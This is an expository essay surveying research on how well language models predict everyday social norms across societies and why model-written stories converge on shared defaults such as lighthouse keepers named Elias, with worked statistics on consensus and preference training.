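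Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ but defend the comparison. They argue that someone who rates how appropriate a behaviour is mostly reports what they take the shared standard to be, rather than their own preference. They cite social psychology research finding that people constantly infer others' attitudes when they make social judgements. On this view, every rating is an estimate of the same cultural standard, and its distance from the average is an error.

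This is convincing for shouting in church, but less so for behaviour that Americans know they disagree about. The ratings can't settle the matter, because a wrong guess about the standard and a different opinion produce the same number.

*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* describes a better comparison, in which 320 people also had to estimate the average rating for such scenarios. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme ratings even when asked for a population average, so the difference in instructions doesn't fully explain the original result. But people made different mistakes, and pooling their estimates improved them dramatically, while pooling the models' estimates hardly helped. Combinations of people and models did best.

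### How many people equal one model?

An average of several people's ratings is usually closer to the group's view than a single person's rating is. The number of people whose ratings must be averaged to match the model's accuracy is therefore more informative than the share of participants the model beats. The published figures allow a rough estimate of that number.

The median standard error of the human averages was 0.32. With 40 ratings per scenario, individual ratings therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2.0 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations. A new group of k people would then differ from the survey's averages by about

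expected error = 0.8 × 2.0 × √(1/k + 1/40)

The 1/40 is there because the survey's averages also come from a limited number of people.

| People in the group | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 0.26 |

By this estimate, GPT-4.5 was about as accurate as the average of six or seven people, Gemini 2.5 Pro as the average of five, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the average of about four. Claude Sonnet 4's rounded estimates had an error of 0.95 and beat 96% of participants, but the average of just three randomly chosen people should do about as well.

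These numbers are approximate because the spread of opinion varied a lot between scenarios, with standard errors from 0.04 to 0.53, and ratings that pile up at 0 or 9 don't follow a bell curve. The number of ratings is also puzzling, because 555 people rating 50 scenarios each would give 50 ratings per scenario, not 40. With 50, the same calculation puts GPT-4.5 at about eight people.

Even a perfect estimate of American opinion would miss the survey's averages by about 0.26, because only a sample of Americans rated each scenario. This sampling noise has little effect on the results for the four models, and ignoring it would lower GPT-4.5's figure only from 6.6 people to 5.6. A better model would be much harder to score, because an error of 0.30 corresponds to about 100 people and an error of 0.26 to about 1,000, and the survey is too small to detect that difference reliably.

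A more direct method gives similar numbers. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, recruited new raters for four sets of published word ratings and counted how many people's ratings he had to average to outperform GPT-4. It took two people for how closely related two uses of a word are, three for how concrete a word is, between five and eight for how much a word resembles its meaning, and 11 for how positive or negative it is. With another measure of correlation, no group was large enough to beat GPT-4 at rating how positive or negative a word is.

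A bias shared by millions of writers would also limit GPT-4.5's accuracy, so none of this means that it learned its norms from seven people. Its pattern of mistakes also differs from a small group's. GPT-4.5 was wrong by more than three points in four of 555 scenarios, while on the assumptions above, the average of seven people would be wrong by that much in about one in 3,000.

### The mistakes models share

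The table shows some of GPT-4.5's ten largest errors and how the other models did on the same scenarios. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

| | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
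| Running at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that three of the models took reading in church to mean reading a book of one's own during the service, while people thought of hymns and scripture. GPT-5 made the opposite error. Strimling and colleagues also suggest that mumbling generally sounds rude but may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. In both cases, the errors may come more from misinterpreting a short description than from misjudging the norm. Testing the models with longer descriptions would show which explanation is right.

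The example of kissing at the movies is more relevant to learning from narratives. All four models rated it as more acceptable than people did. The researchers suspect that books and films often show couples kissing in cinemas but rarely show the people sitting behind them. If so, reporting bias would be affecting how the models rate a norm. The researchers call these explanations speculative, and they did not examine any training text.

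The models' errors were correlated across the 555 scenarios, with pairwise correlations ranging from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Some of this correlation comes from the survey itself, because if the people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually strict, every model's prediction will seem too lenient. On the assumptions used above, this accounts for only about 0.1 of a typical correlation. Averaging all four models would therefore reduce error less than averaging two models with independent errors.

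### Where the knowledge could come from

Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from language alone can produce a sophisticated model of social norms. The models had no direct experience of social situations, but the text they learned from includes several kinds of evidence about norms. Each kind would have different implications for whether models extract a consensus.

Stories show how people react to behaviour, as when passengers stare at a man who sings on the bus. Etiquette advice states the rule outright, so the adviser has already done some of the extraction, and surveys give the average itself. The 555 scenarios extend a 1974 study by the psychologists Price and Bouffard, which used the same kind of scale, so a model might have seen published ratings of similar scenarios. GPT-4.5 probably had not memorised the 2023 ratings, since it was wrong by 4.7 points about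 waving to a friend, but older ratings could still have helped it.

The models may also need to learn far fewer than 555 separate norms. Fighting is unacceptable almost everywhere, and people tolerate almost anything in one's own room. A formula with one number for each behaviour and one for each situation might predict many of the ratings fairly well. Comparing the models' predictions with the formula's would show how much the models have learned about particular combinations, such as reading in church.

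Post-training is another possible source, since people's judgements of a model's answers amount to social feedback. The researchers contrast learning from feedback with statistical learning, but all four models were post-trained assistants, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for possible sources of its answers to moral questions. They looked for phrases from more than 26,000 of its English answers. Of the documents that matched, 96.4% came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training, and over 90% came from a general web crawl. Only about 3% of the words and parts of words in the answers belonged to passages copied exactly, so copying is an unlikely explanation for the answers. The match percentages provide little evidence about the relative importance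 of the two stages, because pretraining uses vastly more text and would supply most of the matches anyway. A web crawl also mixes stories with advice columns and survey reports, so a matching document need not be a story. The researchers caution that a match doesn't prove that a document influenced the answer.

Base models offer better evidence. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, using a theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they found a direction in the model's internal state that distinguished scenarios about that concern from others. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with the concern lay further along it.

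The posts did so for all five concerns in all seven base models, although the separation was sometimes slight, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Pretraining alone therefore seems to teach models to distinguish kinds of moral concern. Post-training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others, and in one Qwen model it weakened all five. However, Yu and colleagues measured what separates moral concerns from breaches of ordinary convention, and most of the 555 scenarios are about ordinary convention. A base model that passed their test might still be unable to predict how Americans rate reading in class.

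Two other comparisons concern attitudes more than predictions. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) compared six open models with and without this kind of further training, and found that it predictably changed how they simulated people's attitudes. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that post-training made Llama and Qwen models more likely to put personal preference above a cultural norm, and DeepSeek and Mistral models less likely to. If models learned norms mainly from post-training, one might expect models from different companies to disagree more than the four in the survey test did. Their agreement is weak evidence that the knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, since the companies may also post-train their models in similar ways.

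Researchers could test directly and fairly cheaply whether post-training helps a model predict a society's norms. They could give a base model the opening of a survey report, with the average ratings for a few scenarios, and let it continue with the remaining ratings. If those were as accurate as the ratings predicted by the assistant trained from it, post-training would have added little.

### When models judge for themselves

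In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models for their own verdicts rather than predictions of what people think. In each of 43,200 prompts, one person either gives something up to help another or refuses to. The prompt gives the other person's reputation, and the model has to call the potential helper good or bad. Cooperation theorists have named four ways of judging these cases.

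| | Helping a good person | Refusing a good person | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Twenty of the 21 models agreed that helping people with good reputations is good and refusing to help them is bad. They disagreed about people with bad reputations, even within one company's family of models. Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to image score, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied a very different norm. Llama 2 13B mixed image score with simple standing, Llama 3.1 8B mixed it with shunning, and Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule. The models' judgments also varied with the kind of help and, to a lesser extent, with names that suggested a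 gender or cultural background.

The differences could matter if people relied on models to judge one another. Pires and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone used the same norm and agreed on each person's reputation. The simulated people cooperated in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image score and 24% under shunning. When they formed opinions privately, stern judging did worst and norms close to image score did better.

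These results are compatible with the accurate predictions of American ratings. The prompts named no population whose opinion the models should estimate, and the researchers had no human verdicts for comparison, so we can't tell which model was closest to public opinion. The models may disagree because people do. If writers are almost evenly divided over whether it is wrong to refuse to help a bad person, a small difference in training could change a model's answer, especially at temperature zero, which this study used. Developers' choices in post-training would explain the disagreement equally well. In a later study of cooperation in groups, *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), two models mostly approved of cooperating and disapproved of refusing, whatever the reputations involved.

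A model can also give different answers when asked to judge than when asked to predict. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested models on decisions about whether to report someone. Their judgments of what a person should do diverged from their predictions of what people would do, and the predictions agreed well with human answers overall. An accurate prediction of a norm is therefore poor evidence that the model will apply that norm in its own judgments.

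Accurate prediction of norms is even weaker evidence of how a model will behave. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this point about Strimling's results in a blog post, *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), distinguishing between knowing a norm and being inclined to follow it. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who draws a comparison with the examinations for officials in imperial China. Candidates had to write convincing essays on Confucian ethics, which showed that they knew what the examiners wanted to read.

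## Whose norms a model gives

GPT-4.5 predicted Americans' ratings well when the prompt specified whose ratings to predict. But someone who asks a model whether it is rude to sing on a bus usually doesn't say where the bus is. Models train on text from many societies that disagree about what is rude, so there may be no single consensus to find.

### When does a group have one consensus?

Anthropologists faced this problem long before language models existed. A researcher who asks villagers which diseases are contagious doesn't know the local answers or which villagers are well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (*Culture as Consensus*, 1986) showed that the researcher can infer both from the pattern of agreement among the villagers, using a method called cultural consensus theory.

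The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally difficult. Each person has a competence D, the probability of knowing the answer to a question. People who don't know guess at random among L options. Two people then give the same answer with probability

P(match) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

For yes-or-no questions, L is 2 and the formula becomes D₁D₂ = 2 × P(match) − 1. Suppose Ana and Ben give the same answer 86% of the time, Ana and Carla 72.5%, and Ben and Carla 70%. The three products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, and the only competences that fit are 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.5 for Carla. The researcher can calculate these without knowing any of the correct answers. The method then infers the correct answers by giving more weight to more competent people. Ana's answer outweighs Ben's or Carla's alone, but if both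 disagree with her, the odds are 27 to 19 that they are right.

Romney and colleagues checked the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they inferred from agreement correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. Because the method recovers the beliefs a group shares, including mistaken ones, the inferred answer key was wrong on one question, where most of the students thought that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

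It also tests whether there is a single answer key. If everyone answers from the same one, differences in competence should explain nearly all the pattern of agreement. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, splits that pattern into components. The largest should be several times the size of the next, and everyone should have a positive score on it. When 24 people in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the two largest components accounted for 69% and 8% of the variance. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they need hot or cold medicines, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores on the largest component. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people did not share a set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines. A researcher could still report the majority answer for almost every disease, but the list would not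 describe a common belief.

### How pooling creates a norm that neither group holds

Suppose two societies of equal size disagree about dinner guests, and that people who don't want one behaviour want the opposite.

| | Society A | Society B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want guests to take off their shoes | 100% | 30% | 65% |
| Want guests to leave some food on the plate | 30% | 100% | 65% |

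Most people in society A want shoes off and plates emptied, while most in society B want shoes on and some food left. Pooling the two societies gives a majority for shoes off and a majority for leaving some food, a combination that is the norm in neither. A model that merged accounts without tracking which society they came from would recommend that combination to everyone.

The test for a single culture catches this only if the groups differ a lot. According to *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), the usual rule is that the largest component should be more than three times the size of the next. For two equally large and equally competent groups answering yes-or-no questions, that ratio is

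ratio = (1 + c)/(1 − c)

where c is the share of questions on which the groups' keys agree minus the share on which they differ. If the keys agree on 75% of the questions, c is 0.5 and the ratio is exactly 3. If they agree on 90%, the ratio is 9, and the two groups easily pass as one culture even though they hold opposite norms on a tenth of the questions. Later versions of the theory, such as the one in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024), allow for several answer keys.

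### Ninety societies

Everyday norms are a case of this kind, since societies agree on a great deal but differ on particular points. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), who also worked on the study of American norms, tested how accurately models estimate these differences. They used a survey from 2023 and 2024 in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations) from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). For each society and scenario, they asked four models five times to estimate the average rating.

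They scored the estimates in two ways. Compression is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. The cross-cultural correlation measures whether the model places societies correctly relative to one another. An invented example with three societies shows that a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression | Correlation |
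|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Model with differences that are too small | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Model with the pattern backwards | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The real models did poorly on both. The last two columns below show how well each model did within a single society, averaged over all 90 societies. "Respondents beaten" is the share of people whose ratings were further from their society's averages than the model's estimates.

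| | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Respondents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

All four models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. A correlation of 0.3 means the estimates account for about 9% of the variation between societies. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

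The high correlations within societies don't contradict this. People everywhere probably find laughing more acceptable at a party than at a funeral, so a model that gave all 90 societies the same ratings could still do well inside most of them. It would miss the differences between societies. Averages over societies also hide a wide range, since Claude Opus 4.6 beat 99% of respondents in its best society and 17% in its worst.

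The survey is an imperfect benchmark because its samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of respondents in the average society were students. But students' ratings closely matched those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. The models tested were also no longer the newest. Eriksson and colleagues used GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 to review drafts of the paper but did not test them.

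### Kissing and newspapers

The models captured differences between societies far better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other three models.

The survey had also asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would object to. The more often people answered that it was vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless, the more accurately the models predicted where people minded it. This held after Eriksson and colleagues allowed for how much societies differed on each scenario. They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity. That fits what is known about reporting bias. Travel writers may well warn couples not to kiss in public, but hardly any will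 explain how people in that country feel about reading newspapers. The study covered only 15 behaviours, though, so the cause could be some other quality that kissing, flirting and swearing share.

Norms also change, and training text comes from many decades. Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, and compared the estimated changes with the changes measured between an older survey and the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios, and the other three models for 46% to 52%. Always guessing that people had become more tolerant would have been right 56% of the time.

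### When the prompt names no country

When the prompt named no society, the models' answers were closer to their own estimates for particular countries than to a world average. A model that had blended all its sources equally might be expected to give something like that average. The closest country was the United States for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was Australia, with the United States just behind. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest.

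This doesn't mean that the models gave American norms. When Eriksson and colleagues compared the same answers with the survey itself, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. The default answers resemble a model's description of Americans, which differs from how real Americans answer. The English prompts may have suggested an English-speaking country, so prompts in another language could produce different default answers.

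### Missing knowledge, poor prompts or poor calibration?

Eriksson and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the small differences between societies in the models' answers, and say their analyses can't separate them. The models may lack information about which societies are stricter, the prompts may fail to bring it out, or the models may have it but be unable to turn it into numbers.

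Poor calibration can't explain the low correlations, because stretching all the estimates for a scenario by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged. Within a society, the models' ratings of different scenarios were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey's, so the models didn't bunch their numbers together in general. Switching to a scale from 0 to 100 made little difference.

The small differences may even be sensible. A person who isn't sure which societies are stricter should guess close to the average for all of them. If a model's estimated differences are k times the real size and have a correlation of r with the real ones, then its squared error, compared with that of a model that correctly gives every society the overall average, is

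relative error = 1 + k² − 2kr

The relative error is lowest when k equals r. GPT-5 has a k of 0.49 and an r of 0.27, which gives a relative error of 0.98, so its estimates of the differences between societies were barely better than no estimates. Enlarging the estimated differences to a realistic size would raise the relative error to 1.46. These figures are rough because k and r are averages over 150 scenarios, but GPT-5's estimated differences seem, if anything, too large given how poorly they match the real pattern.

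The evidence that prompts matter is better. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. On questions about several countries, models from 2024 usually scored at least 10 percentage points higher with an English prompt that named the country than with a prompt in the local language that didn't. Putting a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap.

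But Eriksson and colleagues had already named the society in their main prompts. They tried switching from English to the local language for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, which raised the cross-cultural correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12. The switch also made the estimated differences larger, though not always more accurate. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's compression rose from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia received the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the differences between their ratings, whether the prompt was in Arabic or English.

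A local language is also less useful if the model knows it poorly. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on everyday facts such as the most common snack for schoolchildren. The model got 79% of short answers about France right in French and 67% in English. For Morocco, it did better in English (43%) than in Arabic (31%). The scoring required an exact match after some tidying of word forms, so the true figures are probably higher.

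Missing knowledge therefore looks like the main cause, at least for ordinary behaviours such as talking. Better prompts would probably help a little, and may help more with other kinds of cultural knowledge.

### Meals, weddings and funerals

Models often know local customs well enough to recognise them. Ousidhoum and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 multiple-choice questions with options from different countries, where the right answer was the one most locals had given. It scored 92.7%, compared with 59.5% when it had to supply short answers. A model can sometimes pick the right option by knowing that the other three come from other countries, which is easier than knowing what people in a place usually eat.

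*Global PIQA* (2025) tested local common sense in 136 language varieties, using two-option questions written by native speakers. Some of the best closed models averaged over 90%. In Lingala, a language of central Africa, the best model got 92% of translated general questions right but only 72% of the locally written ones, even though the local questions had two options and the translated ones had four. This suggests that the model could process the language but lacked the local knowledge. Harder local questions could also explain part of the difference, and there were only about 100 questions of each kind.

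A model can know a custom and still fail to use it. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had 108 people from 71 regions of India read 540 stories that six models had written about Indian life. The readers found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories. In an earlier round with GPT-4, one reader objected to a story in which a family cooks fresh khakhra for breakfast, because khakhra is normally a ready-made snack. Another objected to a misattributed wedding ritual. The researchers then turned the readers' objections into questions. The models answered 76.9% of them correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages, so they often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. The 88% also includes clichés, language errors and lapses of logic, so it would overstate how often the models get Indian customs wrong.

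A model can also avoid mistakes by leaving out anything local. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes asking Claude in Romanian how to honour an elderly relative who has died. The answers were in good Romanian but mentioned no Orthodox customs, such as sharing coliva, a sweet wheat dish, at memorial services. This was a single question, but one would expect such answers from a consensus over many societies, since advice about sharing memories works almost anywhere.

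### Agreement within a country

A model might also exaggerate how much the people of one country agree. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, investigated this using cultural consensus theory and the World Values Survey. They used six wordings to ask ten models, including GPT-4o and several smaller open ones, how someone from each of ten countries would answer. They compared agreement among the models' answers with agreement among real respondents.

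The models agreed with one another more than people did on corruption, religion, and science and technology. Their shared answers matched the human consensus on at least 80% of the questions about corruption and religion, but on fewer than half of those about science and technology. On well-being, which covered things such as going without food or medicine, the models agreed with one another less than people did, and their shared answers matched the human consensus on fewer than half of the questions.

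Part of the extra agreement probably comes from the method. "How would someone from Peru answer?" invites a typical answer, and Pothugunta and Lalor sampled the models at a temperature of 0. The theory also requires independent answers, and these were hardly independent because several of the models came from the same companies. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* has a clearer example, in which one model plays four different citizens of each of 20 countries. All 20 groups passed the test for a single culture, and the largest component was typically more than 20 times the size of the next, compared with about nine times for the Guatemalans who agreed so strongly about contagion.

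Naming a country can also make a model's stories more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts, with and without a sentence saying where the user lived. With the sentence, the stories from each of the five models they measured were on average slightly more similar to one another, though for GPT-4o the increase was within the margin of error. Another model also rated the stories written with the sentence as more stereotyped.

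## Why models write such similar stories

In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, a man walking to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's answer and had it write 100 endings, none of which resembles Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. In 16 there is a bakery on the way.

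Researchers call this mode collapse, a model's concentration on a few outputs where many would be acceptable. A consensus in human writing could explain part of it, since policemen do usually give directions, but it is harder to see why human writers would agree on the second left. Low temperature isn't the cause, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.

### How often plots repeat

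Xu and colleagues measured the repetition using 100 story openings. Half came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories based on ideas others post, and half from Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. GPT-4 and Llama 3 each wrote a story from every opening. The researchers divided the human and generated stories into short segments. For each segment, they cut the story off at every earlier point and had the model write 20 new continuations from there. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained a development similar to the one in the segment.

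If p(j) is the share of continuations that contain it when the model has seen the first j segments, the segment's score is

score = −Σ 0.9^j log p(j) / Σ 0.9^j

A high score means the development is rare. If, at every point, half of the continuations contain it, the score is 0.7, and if one in 20 does, the score is 3.0. The weights make repetition count more when the model has seen less of the story.

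Human stories scored more than six points higher than Llama 3's. Llama 3's stories scored only slightly higher when GPT-4 wrote the continuations, by 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts. The two models therefore shared many plot developments, although different companies trained them.

But the continuations always came from a model, so a human story's high score means only that models rarely come up with its plot. If every Reddit writer had used the same twist and no model had, all their stories would have scored highly. Researchers have to compare human stories with each other to find out whether people repeat one another less than models do.

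### Closer to a human story than another human's

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) made that comparison using 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, with two human stories for each. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote two stories per prompt. A judge read a reference story and then chose which of two others had the more similar plot.

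People judged 100 of these comparisons. When the reference story came from one model, they judged another model's story closer to it than a human's 91% of the time. More surprisingly, when the reference came from a person, they judged a model's story closer than another person's in eight of 11 comparisons (73%). That result could be chance, since 11 coin tosses produce eight or more heads about 11% of the time.

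Far more of the comparisons were automated. For the full set of models, software compared descriptions of each story's themes, events and outcome. For smaller groups, GPT-5 was the judge, and the researchers kept only the answers it gave with full confidence.

| Models compared with people | Another person's story is closer to a human story | A model's story is closer |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 30.8% | 69.2% |
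| Four frontier models | 6.8% | 93.2% |
| Mid-sized open models | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Three versions of OLMo 3 7B | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Both methods agreed with the human judges a little over 80% of the time. The choice of human stories may exaggerate the result, because each had at least 100 upvotes. If Reddit users vote for unexpected treatments of a prompt, popular stories will be less alike than ordinary ones.

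Thennal and Hatzel suggest that the larger models converge on a "mean" narrative. As with ratings, an average is closer to a typical person than another person is, and the effect is stronger for stories because they can differ in so many ways. Suppose stories vary independently on several features, each following a bell curve, and a model always writes the story at the centre. With one feature, 65% of the time the model's story is closer to a randomly chosen human story than another human story is. This rises to 77% with three features and 93% with ten, because a second writer may well match the first on one feature but will hardly ever match on all ten.

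The model's story doesn't have to be exactly at the centre. If σ² is the average squared distance of human stories from their centre, the average squared distance between two of them is 2σ², as it was for tips. The average squared distance between a human story and a model's story at a distance d from the centre is σ² + d², so the model's story is closer on average whenever d is smaller than σ. The even split for OLMo 3 7B would be consistent with a default story about as far from the centre as a human one. A model can therefore beat another person in this test with a story that is quite odd in some respects, such as one that is always set in a lighthouse.

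### The lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo 3 model five versions of the prompt "Write a story", none of which specified a subject. They ran each version 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% mention a lighthouse, 26.5% have a character called Elias, and 88.3% contain at least one of 11 words, including lighthouse, Elias, Mara, Elara, clockmaker and librarian. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

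If these stories were a consensus of human fiction, the words should be common in human fiction too. Hamilton and Mimno compared how often the words appear in the generated stories, in about 2,700 recent novels, and in OLMo 3's public training data. The table gives occurrences per million words for five of the words.

| | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's web text | Stories in its post-training data |
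|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

The models share a default story that isn't typical of human stories. Hardly any novelists used the name Elara, so a majority vote among them wouldn't choose it. The models' favorite names also don't match the most popular names for babies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in every language. French was the only language in which any of the top five names was also in the top five of the official name register. That name was Leo, given to 16.6% of characters in the French stories and 0.7% of French babies.

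Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of this pattern in OLMo 3's post-training data. Of the 78,958 stories they found there, 3,053 (just under 4%) contain at least one of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Most of the other stories are quite different. Many are fan fiction about Japanese comics, video games and American cartoons, and some contain crude jokes or adult content.

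A plain mixture of the post-training stories would use one of the 11 words about 4% of the time, and a consensus would use none of them. But a model draws on the sources that fit the prompt. Fan fiction usually answers a request for particular characters, so it should carry little weight when the prompt says only "Write a story". Hamilton and Mimno did find that the lighthouse stories were concentrated in generic fiction. Counting only the stories written for such bare requests would be a fairer test, and might give a much higher share than 4%.

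Their count also leaves out half of the preference data. Each item pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one, and they searched only the accepted answers. Preference training depends on the difference between the two. If lighthouses appear in 8% of accepted stories and 2% of rejected ones, training will favour lighthouses, but a rate of 8% in both would not have that effect.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the lighthouse keeper as one of the safest options, but they leave this for future research. Models may also learn to write these stories from each other's output. Some of OLMo 3's datasets are apparently named after other companies' models, such as DeepSeek's R1, and probably contain answers those models wrote. Training on such answers would help explain why models from four developers tell the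 same story, although only OLMo 3's data is open to inspection.

### How a preference for the familiar narrows a model

People who compare answers for preference training may introduce their own bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters tend to prefer familiar text over equally good but unusual text. They call this typicality bias and connect it with psychological research in which people like things more, and find them more believable, when they are familiar or easy to process.

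Their argument starts from the usual aim of preference training, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for answer y, π(y) the trained model's, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

where β sets the penalty for moving away. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so r(y) − β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

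π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Zhang and colleagues then divide the reward into the answer's real quality, u(y), and a bonus for being typical. They use the starting model's own log probability as the measure of typicality:

r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y)

Substituting this into the solution gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. When α equals β, the power is 2. Three equally good endings with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 then become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect, but here the change is in the model itself. A small preference for the familiar works as a tiebreaker between equally good answers, and fiction has a great many of these.

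Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. On average, raters found the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each ±0.07.

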